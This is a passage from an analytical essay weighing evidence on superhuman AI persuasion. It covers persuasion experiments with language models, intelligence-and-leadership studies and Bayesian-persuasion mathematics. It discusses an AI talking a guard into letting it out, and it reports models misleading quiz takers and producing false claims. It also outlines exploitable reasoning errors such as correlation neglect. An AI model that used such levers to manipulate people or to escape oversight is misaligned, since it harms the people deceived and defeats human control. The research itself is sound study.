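For short conversations, though, a large AI company could easily afford to have a model practise on people. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used 56,283 political conversations to train a reward model, a second program that predicts how far a possible reply would move the listener. Persuasive conversations in their experiments lasted nine minutes on average. At that rate, the training data would have taken about 8,400 hours of people's time, or a little over four years of full-time work for one person. If each participant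 received an illustrative wage of £12 an hour, the conversations would cost about £100,000. A chess program can still play far more games than that in an afternoon.

Some people reply that chatbot companies already have the data. Their records cover a vast number of conversations, including some that end with the user saying the chatbot has changed their mind. MIRI makes a similar point about medicine. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years sees 100,000 patients, roughly as many as Britain's National Health Service sees in 3.6 hours. A system trained on one year of the service's records would have the equivalent of 50,000 years of a doctor's experience.

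Chat records are less useful for measuring persuasion than they look. A user who writes "you've convinced me" may have been nearly convinced at the start, while many unconvinced users close the window without saying so. Nobody knows what either would have thought without the conversation. A company could solve that problem by giving different replies to randomly chosen users and comparing what they say afterwards, but it would still learn mostly about what people say at the end of a chat.

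The other reply is that a system able to imitate someone closely enough could try a thousand arguments on the imitation, then use the best one on the real person. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model is a crude version of this idea. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the one with the highest effect predicted by the reward model was sent. With openly available models, this raised the average effect on people's agreement by 2.32 points on a 0-to-100 scale, from a baseline of 7.3. With commercial models, the average gain was 0.63 points, and one of the two studies found no gain. The researchers suggest that a commercial model's replies may be more alike, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

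Practice on simulated voters can therefore help, at least a little. But a more thorough search would also be more likely to find arguments that, because of mistakes in the simulation, persuade simulated voters but not real ones. The developer would need to go back to testing on real people to notice those.

### Clever people as persuaders

If intelligence brought great influence, one might expect intelligent people to have a lot of it. Psychologists have studied this mostly through leadership and negotiation, which both depend partly on persuasion. Judge, Colbert and Ilies combined 151 samples in *Intelligence and leadership* (2004) and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after they corrected for the limited range of intelligence among the people studied. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

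With a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership, someone more intelligent than 98 per cent of people would on average be a better leader than about 70 per cent of people. This advantage is real but modest, and the researchers called the correlation considerably lower than previously thought. They also found that leadership was more closely related to how intelligent people seemed to others than to their scores on written tests. Perhaps followers assume that their leaders are intelligent, or perhaps seeming intelligent is part of leading well.

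Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013) combined the available studies in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence* and found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and several personality traits predicted how well negotiators did. They concluded that negotiation researchers had been wrong in their long-held belief that differences between individuals hardly mattered.

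The effects of intelligence on negotiations seem to be small, however. In *Sense and sensibility*, Schlegel, Mehu and colleagues (2017) list four earlier studies in which more intelligent negotiators reached deals worth slightly more to the two sides together. In their own experiment, 65 pairs of people, mostly students at a Swiss university, played a recruiter and a new employee who had to agree on eight terms such as salary and holidays. They earned real money based on the deal they made. Intelligence had no detectable effect on the results, but the experiment was too small to rule out a weak one. People who were good at recognising emotions did reach deals with a higher total value, but it was their partners who earned more. Their partners also found them more likable and cooperative. This is a reason not to assume that someone who reads people well will use the skill to get their own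 way.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed in 1985 that too much intelligence can reduce a person's influence. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, explain the theory and test it. It assumes that people have trouble following someone whose intelligence is more than about one standard deviation above their own, which is 16 points on the IQ scale that Simonton used. It also assumes that anyone more intelligent than the leader is a potential critic. Let z be the leader's distance above the group's average in standard deviations, and let Φ(z) be the share of a normally distributed group that falls below z. Then

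influence = [Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)].

The first bracket is the share of the group that is less intelligent than the leader but close enough to follow, and the second is the share that could find fault with the leader. For a leader of average intelligence, the formula gives −0.16 because the critics outnumber the followers. It peaks at 0.19 when z = 0.5 + ln 2, or about 1.2, an IQ of 119 in a group that averages 100. At three standard deviations above average, it falls to 0.02 because hardly anyone can understand the leader, although almost no critics are left.

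The study used 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies. Their subordinates, colleagues and bosses rated their leadership, and 171 of the managers had taken an intelligence test. The researchers assumed that the people being led had an average IQ of about 106, and so predicted that managers with an IQ of about 124 would be rated highest. Ratings peaked at an IQ of about 120, within the margin of error of the prediction, and were lower for managers well above that.

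These ratings show how good a leader someone seems, which may differ from how good a leader they are, as Antonakis and colleagues emphasise. Historians tend to judge that American presidents with higher estimated intelligence performed better in office, but the brightest presidents won their elections by the narrowest margins. Antonakis and colleagues quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb's cynical remark that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". The votes matter more for the transfer premise than the historians' verdicts, because votes measure whether people were won over.

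There are good reasons not to apply the formula literally to a machine five standard deviations above us, which would leave it about three followers in every 100,000 people. Antonakis and colleagues say that the decline in influence disappears if a leader can make the message clear to everyone without putting anyone off. A manager addressing a whole department can rarely do this, because a speech simple enough for the slowest listener may strike others as condescending or shallow. A chatbot talks to people one at a time, so it can give an economist the equations and explain the same policy to her nephew with a story about pocket money.

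Simonton's simplest model leaves out comprehension and critics, so influence depends only on the share of people the leader outranks in intelligence. Moving from an IQ of 100 to 116 raises that share from 50 to 84 per cent, and the next 16 points raise it only to 98. Under this model, a machine that outranked everybody would have the maximum influence, and becoming a thousand times more capable would add nothing. But the model assumes this result by counting only rank. Neither the model nor any of the studies of human leaders and negotiators can settle whether a mind far above the cleverest human could persuade people better than one just above, since the studies cover only the narrow range of human intelligence.

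### Persuasiveness as models grow

Language models vary much more widely in ability. Researchers can give the same task to a model that barely writes grammatical English and to one that passes law exams, then compare the results. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 models in the spring of 2024. The smallest had 70 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. The researchers assumed 300 billion for the two largest, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, whose makers keep the figure secret. Each model wrote messages of about 200 words on ten American policy issues, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. The 25,982 American participants gave their opinions after reading one message or none.

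A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points. Each doubling of size added about 0.9 points, so the same gain required ever larger increases in size. Gains were hard to detect among the largest models, and the two commercial models were not significantly more persuasive than one with 7 billion parameters.

To explain why larger models were more persuasive, the researchers checked whether each message was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the correct side. Nothing else they measured, including length and emotional language, predicted persuasiveness, and after they accounted for these three basics, model size no longer had a significant effect. Small models often failed at the basics, while the largest never did. This suggests that larger models were more persuasive mainly because they could do the task properly. If so, even bigger models have little more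 to gain from improving at these basics. The researchers add that they did not design the experiment to prove this explanation.

The researchers also extrapolated their results to larger models that nobody had built. On the best-fitting curve, a model with 30 trillion parameters, a hundred times as many as they assumed for the largest models tested, would be only 1.25 points more persuasive. A curve that fitted somewhat worse gave up to 5 points. The difference between these estimates could decide an election, so the data are a much better guide to the models tested than to models a hundred times larger. A clever persuader also has little chance to show its ability in a fixed 200-word message, where it can't ask questions or answer objections.

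In the *Levers* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conducted between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults exchanged messages with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. Conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than a fixed message with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 52 per cent more persuasive with GPT-4.5. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect.

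In this study too, larger models were more persuasive. Across all models, using ten times as much computing in initial training was associated with an extra 1.59 points of persuasion. But commercial models on their own showed no reliable trend. GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 were probably much larger than GPT-4o, yet a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was more persuasive than either.

That version was also more persuasive than an earlier one of the same size, from August 2024. The two differed in their post-training, the further training of a finished model to change how it behaves. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, but the change increased persuasiveness by more than the predicted gain from a hundred times as much computing. The table compares the main factors that Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

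| Change | Estimated gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing, all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times the computing, commercial models only | 0.32 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
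| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.43 |

In these experiments, information about the listener helped the models surprisingly little. They could use a person's starting opinion and the reasons they gave for it, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. The success of the 2025 models therefore did not come from understanding individual listeners, which is usually how the machine wins in stories about superintelligent persuasion. However, a friend knows far more about someone than these models did, and a more capable system might make better use of the same facts.

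The models owed much of their persuasiveness to the amount of information they supplied. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Instructing a model to rely on facts and evidence had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Techniques that psychologists have developed for human persuaders were less effective, and instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out and discuss their personal experience, did worse than the simple instruction. These results give the transfer premise limited support, since wide knowledge and quick recall are part of general ability. But a system that persuades by producing more facts than the listener has heard before may gain little once it has produced all the relevant ones.

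Many of the extra claims were also wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. That version was already about 13 percentage points less accurate than its predecessor. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly further, but it became no more persuasive. The inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of producing many claims quickly. It could make a model less persuasive when listeners check what they hear, which few people do during a nine-minute survey.

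### Extending the trend

The *Levers* figures allow a simple calculation of what greater scale alone might bring. The researchers put the effect of the leading models of the time at 10.6 points. If the trend continued, the effect of a model trained with m times as much computing would be

effect = 10.6 + 1.59 × log₁₀(m).

If the trend held, ten times as much computing would produce a persuasive effect of 12.2 points, a hundred times would produce 13.8, and a million times about 20. Reaching 50 points would require multiplying computing by ten about 25 times over, which is physically unrealistic. Combining the most persuasive model, instructions, post-training and personal information raised the average effect to an estimated 15.9 points without any increase in scale, and to 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. Reaching the 15.9-point average through scale alone would require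 roughly 2,000 times as much computing.

A gain of two or three points would matter in a close election, so the trend somewhat supports the moderate version of the argument. It doesn't support the strong version, because nothing in these results suggests that larger models were about to make listeners unable to resist persuasion, even on policy questions that many of them probably didn't care much about.

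But the trend can't rule out a sudden improvement either. It describes what happened as developers used more computing in the initial training of models up to May 2025. Post-training had already changed GPT-4o's effect by more than the formula predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing, and much of the later progress in mathematics and programming came from reinforcement learning, which the formula does not measure. The gap premise also concerns systems far more capable than any of the 19 models, and these might differ in ways that matter more than size, such as planning a conversation several replies ahead.

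## How much room there is above the best human persuaders

If the headroom premise is false, the best human persuaders have already moved people about as far as anyone could, and a machine could be far more intelligent than Bill Clinton and still win over hardly any more voters than he did.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there is much room. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that many real-world tasks have a high "irreducible error", which no amount of skill can remove because the outcome depends partly on chance. They think people already perform close to the limit in forecasting and persuasion. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

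Chance limits forecasters more directly than persuaders, because a forecaster has to get individual cases right, while a persuader can succeed by raising an average. Nobody can tell which of a thousand households will answer a charity's letter, since that may depend on who opens it and in what mood, but one letter may still bring in twice as many replies as another. So the fact that individuals are unpredictable doesn't show how high the average could go. At least for opinions, the best human persuaders don't seem to be at the limit, since Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI moved people further than champion debaters did. But Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast was about persuading people to act against their self-interest, which makes it much harder to refute.

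### Acting against one's own interest

Changing an answer on a questionnaire has no consequences for the person answering. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that researchers often use such answers to judge how dangerous an AI's persuasion might be. Their example is *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which some tests only asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. In others, the AI tried to persuade them to donate a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity without any pressure, so success in those tests is weak evidence that an AI could talk someone into a dangerous act. The same objection applies to the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that AI raised more for charity than professional canvassers.

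The forecast's meaning depends on whether the person being persuaded must know that the act will hurt them. Someone who sends their savings to a fake investment fund acts against their own interest while believing the opposite. If such cases count, swindlers succeed every day, and the forecast is only that AI will be no better than they are. If the person must know about the harm, human persuaders hardly ever succeed, and a machine that succeeded fairly regularly would refute the forecast.

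Some feared outcomes don't require anyone to act against their own interest. A single vote for the wrong party does the voter almost no harm, and a general who joins a successful coup may gain a lot from it. So AI could swing elections even if the forecast is correct. The forecast matters most for people such as the guard at the terminal, who would probably lose his job if he let the AI out, and would lose far more if the pessimists are right about what happens next.

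A proper test would give participants something real to lose and set AI and trained human persuaders the same task. It would also need a control group that met no persuader, to show how many people would have made the same choice anyway, and an agreed definition of a meaningful lead. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they haven't settled on that definition, because they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. A machine might win only because it could keep arguing for nine hours. Research ethics also limit the stakes, since no university would let researchers try to talk people out of their savings.

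The closest thing to such a test is a quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). Participants earned money for correct answers to ten questions with two options each. While they answered, a chat partner tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The partner was either the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid for succeeding. When the partner pushed the wrong answer, participants chose it 46 per cent of the time with Claude and 35 per cent with a human.

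This counts against the forecast, but only mildly. Each question had only two options, so many people would have chosen some of the wrong answers anyway. The human persuaders had a reason to try hard but no training, whereas the forecast is about trained humans. The quiz takers also didn't know which answers would cost them money, so the experiment tests whether AI can deceive people about their interests, not whether it can get them to ignore those interests. Claude's influence faded over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders' did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that people complied less once they found the AI unreliable.

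An experiment from November 2026 used larger sums. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (2026) reports on 450 people who decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed what people did with the money. However, the partners were there to advise, and an adviser with no stake in the decision may not try hard to change it.

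### The prosecutor and the judge

The headroom can be calculated exactly for one idealised kind of listener. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions whether or not the defendants are guilty, and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The judge is "Bayesian", meaning she revises her beliefs exactly as the laws of probability require. She initially thinks a defendant is 30 per cent likely to be guilty, and she convicts if the evidence raises this to at least 50 per cent.

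The prosecutor designs the investigation, choosing which tests to run and which witnesses to question. He must report the result in full, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

Suppose that 100 such defendants come before her, of whom 30 are guilty. She acquits them all if the investigation reveals nothing, and convicts the 30 guilty ones if it reveals everything. The prosecutor can do better with a deliberately imprecise test. It comes out positive for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and negative for the other 40. The judge knows that half the people who test positive are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict all 60.

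No other investigation can produce more convictions, for a simple reason:

1. The judge convicts only when at least half of the people with that evidence against them are guilty.
2. Only 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty.
3. She can therefore convict at most 60, because any larger group would be less than half guilty.

More generally, let p be the judge's starting belief, t the belief at which she acts and c the share of cases in which she acts. At least t × c of all the defendants must be both guilty and convicted, and that share can't exceed p. So

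c ≤ p / t,

which gives 0.3 / 0.5 = 60 per cent. The rule underneath is that her beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to the belief she started with. Here she ends up at 50 per cent in 60 cases and at zero in the other 40, which averages to 30.

A more demanding judge leaves the prosecutor much less room. If she requires 90 per cent certainty, the prosecutor can win at most 33 convictions in 100 cases. At 99 per cent the limit is about 30.3, so the prosecutor can get all the guilty people convicted but hardly any innocent ones.

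These limits don't depend on how clever the prosecutor is. If the right tests were available, a law student who understood the trick could get 60 convictions from the first judge, and a superintelligence could get no more. Greater ability could help find those tests. Reaching 99 per cent takes nearly conclusive proof, and a brilliant investigator might find proof of guilt that everybody else had missed. But the investigator would then be persuading the judge with the truth, which is seldom what people fear from a superintelligence.

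The same formula applies to the guard at the terminal. Suppose he thinks letting the AI out has a one in 1,000 chance of being safe, and he would do it only if he were 95 per cent sure it was safe. If he reasons as the judge does, the most skilful possible persuader could convince about one such guard in 950.

This example also bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's clause about self-interest. A judge who acquits all 100 defendants is right about 70 of them. With the blurred test, she correctly acquits 40 and correctly convicts 30, so she is again right about 70. The prosecutor has gone from no convictions to 60 without making her any worse at her job by her own standard. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) gives the general reason: in the standard model, persuasion can't leave the listener worse off on average, because she could always ignore the evidence and act as she would have without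 it. But a perfect reasoner could still be led to do great harm to others, as when the judge convicts 30 innocent people.

### How a persuader could get past the limit

The limit assumes that the judge updates her beliefs correctly, understands how the prosecutor chose the evidence and has fixed aims. It also assumes that her starting estimate is right. If 80 of the 100 defendants were really guilty, an honest investigation would convict 80. A persuader whose case the facts don't support can exceed the limit only with a listener for whom at least one of the other three assumptions fails.

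Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their result is an upper limit even when the speaker is free to say anything, true or false, provided that the listener understands the speaker's incentives. A judge who knows that the prosecutor will say "guilty" whatever he finds learns nothing from hearing it. Lies succeed with people who misjudge how likely the speaker is to lie, as someone might when a caller sounds like their daughter.

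This is why the model offers limited reassurance about real AI systems. *Bayesian Persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2022) asked whether the model could help people learn from a persuasive AI. One respondent pointed out that an AI might get the judge to do something other than update correctly. Another noted that the model assumes a truthful expert, although getting an AI to be truthful is the harder problem.

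People update incorrectly, and economists have calculated what a persuader could gain from some of their mistakes. In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Azrieli and Das (2025) study a judge who moves only part of the way towards the belief that the evidence supports. Suppose she starts out 25 per cent sure that a defendant is guilty, convicts at 50 per cent and always moves halfway. To get her to 50 per cent, the prosecutor needs evidence that supports 75 per cent, so with a single report he can get at most 33 defendants in 100 convicted (25 / 0.75). If she updated correctly, he could get 50 convicted.

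Her stubbornness protects her less if the prosecutor can present repeated reports. Because she never quite rules out guilt, he can keep presenting evidence even after a result that should have cleared the defendant. Azrieli and Das prove only that, with unlimited reports, he can't get more than 62.5 convictions in 100.

*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2025) considers a judge who gives too little weight to her prior beliefs. In one version of this mistake, a report with no information replaces her odds of guilt with their square root. A 30 per cent probability of guilt (odds of 3 to 7) then becomes about 40 per cent. The prosecutor can start with an empty report and present his real evidence once her belief has moved towards 50 per cent.

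There is no limit on persuasion if the listener makes a different mistake, which economists call correlation neglect, and treats several reports as independent when they all come from one source. Suppose a rumour is twice as likely to circulate if the defendant is guilty. Hearing it once should raise the judge's belief in guilt from 30 to 46 per cent. If she hears it from ten people who all got it from the same place, and counts it ten times, she becomes 99.8 per cent sure. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) proves that a sender with an unlimited number of messages can make such a listener believe whatever the sender likes.

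Most people presumably make this mistake some of the time and to some degree, so the mathematics doesn't show how much headroom there is, only where it might be. A dozen fake accounts repeating a rumour may exploit correlation neglect better than one brilliant argument, and running them doesn't take much intelligence. To that extent, this kind of headroom makes the access premise more important and the capability gap less important.

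The remaining assumption is that the listener's aims are fixed. Kamenica and Gentzkow exclude payments and anything else that changes what the judge gains or loses by her choice, and their prosecutor can't make her stop caring about innocent people. Human persuaders do sometimes change what people care about, and no formula limits how far such a change can go. A recruit to a religious order may come to want a life that would have appalled him two years earlier, though the change usually takes months and the company of other believers.

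### Many persuaders in one

One argument that there is plenty of room above the best human persuaders is that different persuaders work on different people. A salesman, a preacher and a politician may each have a very strong effect on some people and none on others, and most people are probably susceptible to somebody. A machine that could imitate all of them and choose the right one for each listener might win over most people using only techniques that humans already have. Some supporters call this taking the "convex hull" of human ability, a term from geometry for the smallest shape without dents that encloses a set of points.

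The argument depends on how much overlap there is between the people whom different persuaders can win over. Hypothetically, ten persuaders might each be able to win over 20 per cent of a crowd. If being susceptible to one of them has no connection with being susceptible to another, the share that none of them can win over is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, and a perfect combination of the ten would win over the other 89 per cent. But if all ten appeal to the same fifth of the crowd, the combination would still win over only 20 per cent. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, and supporters of the argument offer no measurement of the overlap.

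A machine that could copy many persuaders' styles would also have to pick the right one on the first or second attempt, since a listener who has just been preached at is unlikely to give a sales pitch a fair hearing. It may be unable to copy some strengths, such as a war record or a commanding physical presence. Sceptics add that great persuaders owe a lot to circumstances. Most famous politicians rose to power once or twice, in one country, at a moment that suited them. Salespeople need some skill, but beyond that their success may depend mostly on finding the right customers and making a lot of calls.

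Even a perfect combination would do no better with a given listener than the human best suited to that listener. It would be superhuman because it could persuade more people than any one human could, which is enough for the moderate version of the argument. But this gives no reason to think a machine could persuade a guard whom no human could have persuaded.

Tailoring might make a machine more persuasive still, because it would fit its words to the individual instead of choosing among existing styles. The machine could act like a politician who spends fifteen minutes alone with every voter and keeps bringing up, apparently unprompted, the things that voter thinks true and important. A human candidate doesn't have time to do this. Tailoring would work less well among neighbours who told each other what the machine had said.

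Experiments on tailoring messages to individuals have had mixed results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts two findings. In 2024, Matz and colleagues found that AI messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than unmatched ones, while in 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues found small gains. One possible explanation for small gains is that people differ less than one might think in what persuades them. Advertisers already divide their audiences into types, and if a hundred types capture most of the differences, knowing the individual would add little.

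### Inputs that cause errors

The arguments so far concern better versions of what human persuaders already do. A stranger kind of influence works on neural networks, the programs behind language models and image recognition. An attacker can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that nobody notices, yet the program labels it a lorry. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. If brains have similar weaknesses, some sequence of words or sounds might make a person take a particular action without giving them any reason to take it.

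The most reliable way to find an adversarial example for an image classifier is to work with a copy of the classifier. The attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the output, make a small change and repeat this thousands of times, and the classifier keeps no record of earlier attempts. Nobody has a working copy of a living person's brain on which to test persuasion this way. The person also remembers earlier attempts, may find them odd and can leave.

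People who take the possibility seriously often point to computer security, where attacks that sound absurd have worked. Researchers once recovered a secret key from a Samsung phone without touching it. They filmed the power light of a pair of speakers plugged into the same USB hub, because the light flickered slightly as the phone did its calculations. Most people know little about how their own minds can be influenced, so they could overlook a weakness there just as they would have overlooked that light. Resolving to refuse everything may not be a complete defence. A listener who becomes sure that he can't be fooled may agree to another conversation, even if getting him to do so was the AI's only goal.

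The phone attack is good evidence that complicated systems have weaknesses their owners haven't imagined, but weaker evidence that anyone could exploit such weaknesses in a brain through conversation. The researchers understood the phone's circuits, and they needed it to keep using the same key for about an hour. A person doesn't repeat the same thought that long while someone takes measurements. In *slightly super persuasion will do*, a friend of the writer also objects that people, unlike software, adapt to new exploits. The writer replies that a superintelligence could do what powerful figures from history did.

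Some physical inputs bypass a person's judgement. Flashing lights can trigger seizures in some people with epilepsy. In rats, scientists have triggered and suppressed seizures by activating particular neurons, but this required putting light-sensitive proteins into the brain and shining light on it directly. A seizure is also a general breakdown of normal activity, which is probably far easier to cause than a sequence of useful actions such as walking to a cabinet and taking out the right key.

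Hypnosis looks more like the thing people fear, since the hypnotist uses only words and the subject may do things that seem out of character. But most accounts agree that a hypnotist can't make people do just anything, and in particular can't make them harm themselves or others. The subject has to be suggestible and in a setting where they are ready to be hypnotised, and some of what happens may be people playing along. A machine that understood why hypnosis works might do it more reliably, but hypnotising unwilling people could still be vastly harder than hypnotising willing ones. Similarly, a car dealer who is good at selling to people who came in to buy a car would find it close to impossible to sell one to a passer-by who doesn't want it, and getting slightly better at selling would hardly help.

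### Half the pieces

The economist Bryan Caplan has said he is confident that no intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. He is probably right, partly because anyone can do so little with ten words. A persuader can be limited by what it knows about the listener and what it can do to them, as well as by its intelligence.

A chess program far better than any human would still lose to a mediocre player if it started with only half its pieces. Likewise, a machine that could do nothing but send a stranger 500 words might fail at a task that a far less intelligent machine with a body could manage easily. Some handicaps are too great for any amount of skill to overcome, but being limited to text isn't necessarily one of them, since strong chess programs can start without a knight and still beat most players. The two sides disagree about whether a long conversation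 is more like playing without a knight or without half the pieces.

Lack of information may be the more serious handicap. A persuader who sees only a person's typed replies may learn enough to make a tempting offer, because most people want money, but not enough to find the unusual sentence that would work on that particular person. An attacker who sees only a computer's screen has a similar problem, because Windows and Linux can display the same picture, and an attack designed for one will usually fail on the other.

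Brains may also be too unpredictable for elaborate schemes. Weather forecasts get worse with each day ahead because small errors in the starting measurements grow, and the same could be true of forecasts of someone's thoughts. Simulating a brain accurately might take more computing power than even a very advanced system would have. These are good reasons to doubt that a machine could plan an hour's conversation in advance and reliably predict how it would end. They matter less for a machine that adjusts its approach after each reply.

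### From the car dealer to remote control

People who argue about superhuman persuasion often have very different abilities in mind. In 2026, one writer published a scale online that helps separate these abilities. It has five levels, with two branches at the fourth. The last column of the table compares each level with the evidence at the end of 2026.

| Level | What the AI could do | Evidence |
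|---|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Persuade people of some things, but less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesman | AI has reached this level |
| 2. Ordinary human | Persuade as well as a friend who badly wants something, or the best salesman at the local car dealer | AI has reached or passed it in short text conversations, but not clearly elsewhere |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history, and get some people to devote their lives to a new cause | A few humans seem to have done it, with help from circumstances |
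| 4a. Leader at scale | Do the same with very many people at once, suiting the approach to each | Indirect only: AI can talk to millions, but the gains from tailoring are uncertain |
| 4b. Hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means nobody understands | None for AI; hypnosis offers weak support at best |
| 5. Total control | Make a person do anything their body is capable of | None |

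The writer would be surprised if anything above level 4a were possible. This one person's judgement fits the evidence fairly well. The experiments on opinions and quizzes concern the second level, and are far from showing that a machine could get someone to give up their job and family for a cause.

Getting from the second level to the third may take more than skill with words. Much everyday persuasion involves giving people something they want, and an AI has no money, social status or company to offer unless somebody provides them. It can offer good advice, and someone whose adviser has been right a hundred times may follow the next suggestion without much thought. Gaining influence this way depends more on general intelligence than on skill at persuasion, which gives the transfer premise some support. But it takes time, and the AI has to keep being right.

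The strong version of the argument requires a machine at or near level 4b, while the moderate version requires one somewhat above level 3 or at level 4a. A machine at level 4a could be no more persuasive than a great human leader in any single conversation and still have far more influence than any leader has had, because it could hold millions of conversations at the same time.

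## Experiments that set AI against human persuaders

The most direct way to measure the influence gap is to give AI systems and people the same persuasive task and compare how much they sway their audience. In comparable studies released by early 2025, neither was more persuasive on average. A year later, AI systems outperformed champion debaters and professional fundraisers in text conversations, but their advantage over the debaters disappeared when the AI systems had to write as slowly and briefly as people do.

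### How to read a persuasion trial

In a typical trial, each participant first rates a statement, such as "Britain should keep the monarchy", from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). A computer then assigns the chats at random. Some participants chat with an AI that argues for the statement, some chat with a person who does the same, and a control group chats about something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

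People who choose to discuss the monarchy with a chatbot may differ from people who would rather talk to a canvasser. If a computer assigns participants at random, large groups will be much alike in age, politics and stubbornness, so a sizeable difference in their final ratings can be attributed to the chats. The trial also needs a control group, because ratings can change even when nobody tries to persuade the participants. They may click carelessly the first time, think harder the second time, or guess what the researchers hope to see. If average agreement rises from 40 to 55 in the AI group and from 40 to 42 in the control group, the effect of the AI is 13 points, the difference between the two increases.

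The first rating also makes the estimate more precise, because people's opinions differ far more at the start than any chat is likely to change them. In simplified form, researchers fit the equation

final rating = a + b × first rating + issue + partner + chance.

The "partner" term, which the researchers want to estimate, is the difference that a given kind of persuader makes compared with the control chat, among people who started from the same rating and discussed the same issue.

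An effect of 13 points is an average, so everyone may have moved 13 points, or a quarter may have moved 52 and the rest not at all. The figure doesn't mean that 13 per cent of people changed sides, since someone who goes from 20 to 33 still disagrees. It is easier to interpret when the outcome is an action. If 30 per cent of the control group and 43 per cent of the AI group sign a petition, the effect is 13 extra signatures for every 100 people.

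Researchers usually report a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval for one persuader's lead over another runs from 3 to 6 points, the first persuader is very probably better. If it runs from −2 to 2, the trial has found no difference, but a small one may exist.

### The first comparisons

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. They searched for work released up to May 2025 and kept only studies that directly compared AI with human persuasion, which gave them 12 comparisons. Because the studies used different scales, they converted each result into a common measure, Hedges' g, which is roughly

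g = (average with AI − average with humans) / standard deviation.

The combined result favoured AI by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, AI's lead is 0.6 points, and the data are compatible with anything from a human lead of about 1.4 points to an AI lead of about 2.8.

That average combines very different comparisons. Five of the 12 used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were outdated by 2026, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. Another comparison came from the quiz experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues, which other papers often cite under the name of another author, Schoenegger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet misled people more often than paid human persuaders did in that experiment, so the average of nearly zero includes a clear win for AI. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about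 three quarters of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies and the rest is due to chance.

Hölbling and colleagues also estimated how the model, topic and format affected the results. When they considered all three together, AI did better in conversations than in single messages. But GPT-3 also came out as more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. They warn that the analysis, which estimated five effects from only 12 results, may have fitted chance patterns in the data.

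Tadepalli sees this review and the contests of 2026 as part of one trend, in which AI first caught up with ordinary persuaders and then overtook the best. He or she is probably right about the direction, but the speed is harder to judge because researchers changed the task as well as the models. Later studies more often used live conversations, which favor AI because it can answer any objection immediately.

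### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

The best evidence on the influence gap comes from a paper that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) released in June as *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* and later revised and retitled. It reports four experiments, run from October 2025 to May 2026, that covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The experiments were preregistered, which means the researchers published their plans before collecting data and so could not choose the most flattering analysis afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, supported the work and employs several of the researchers.

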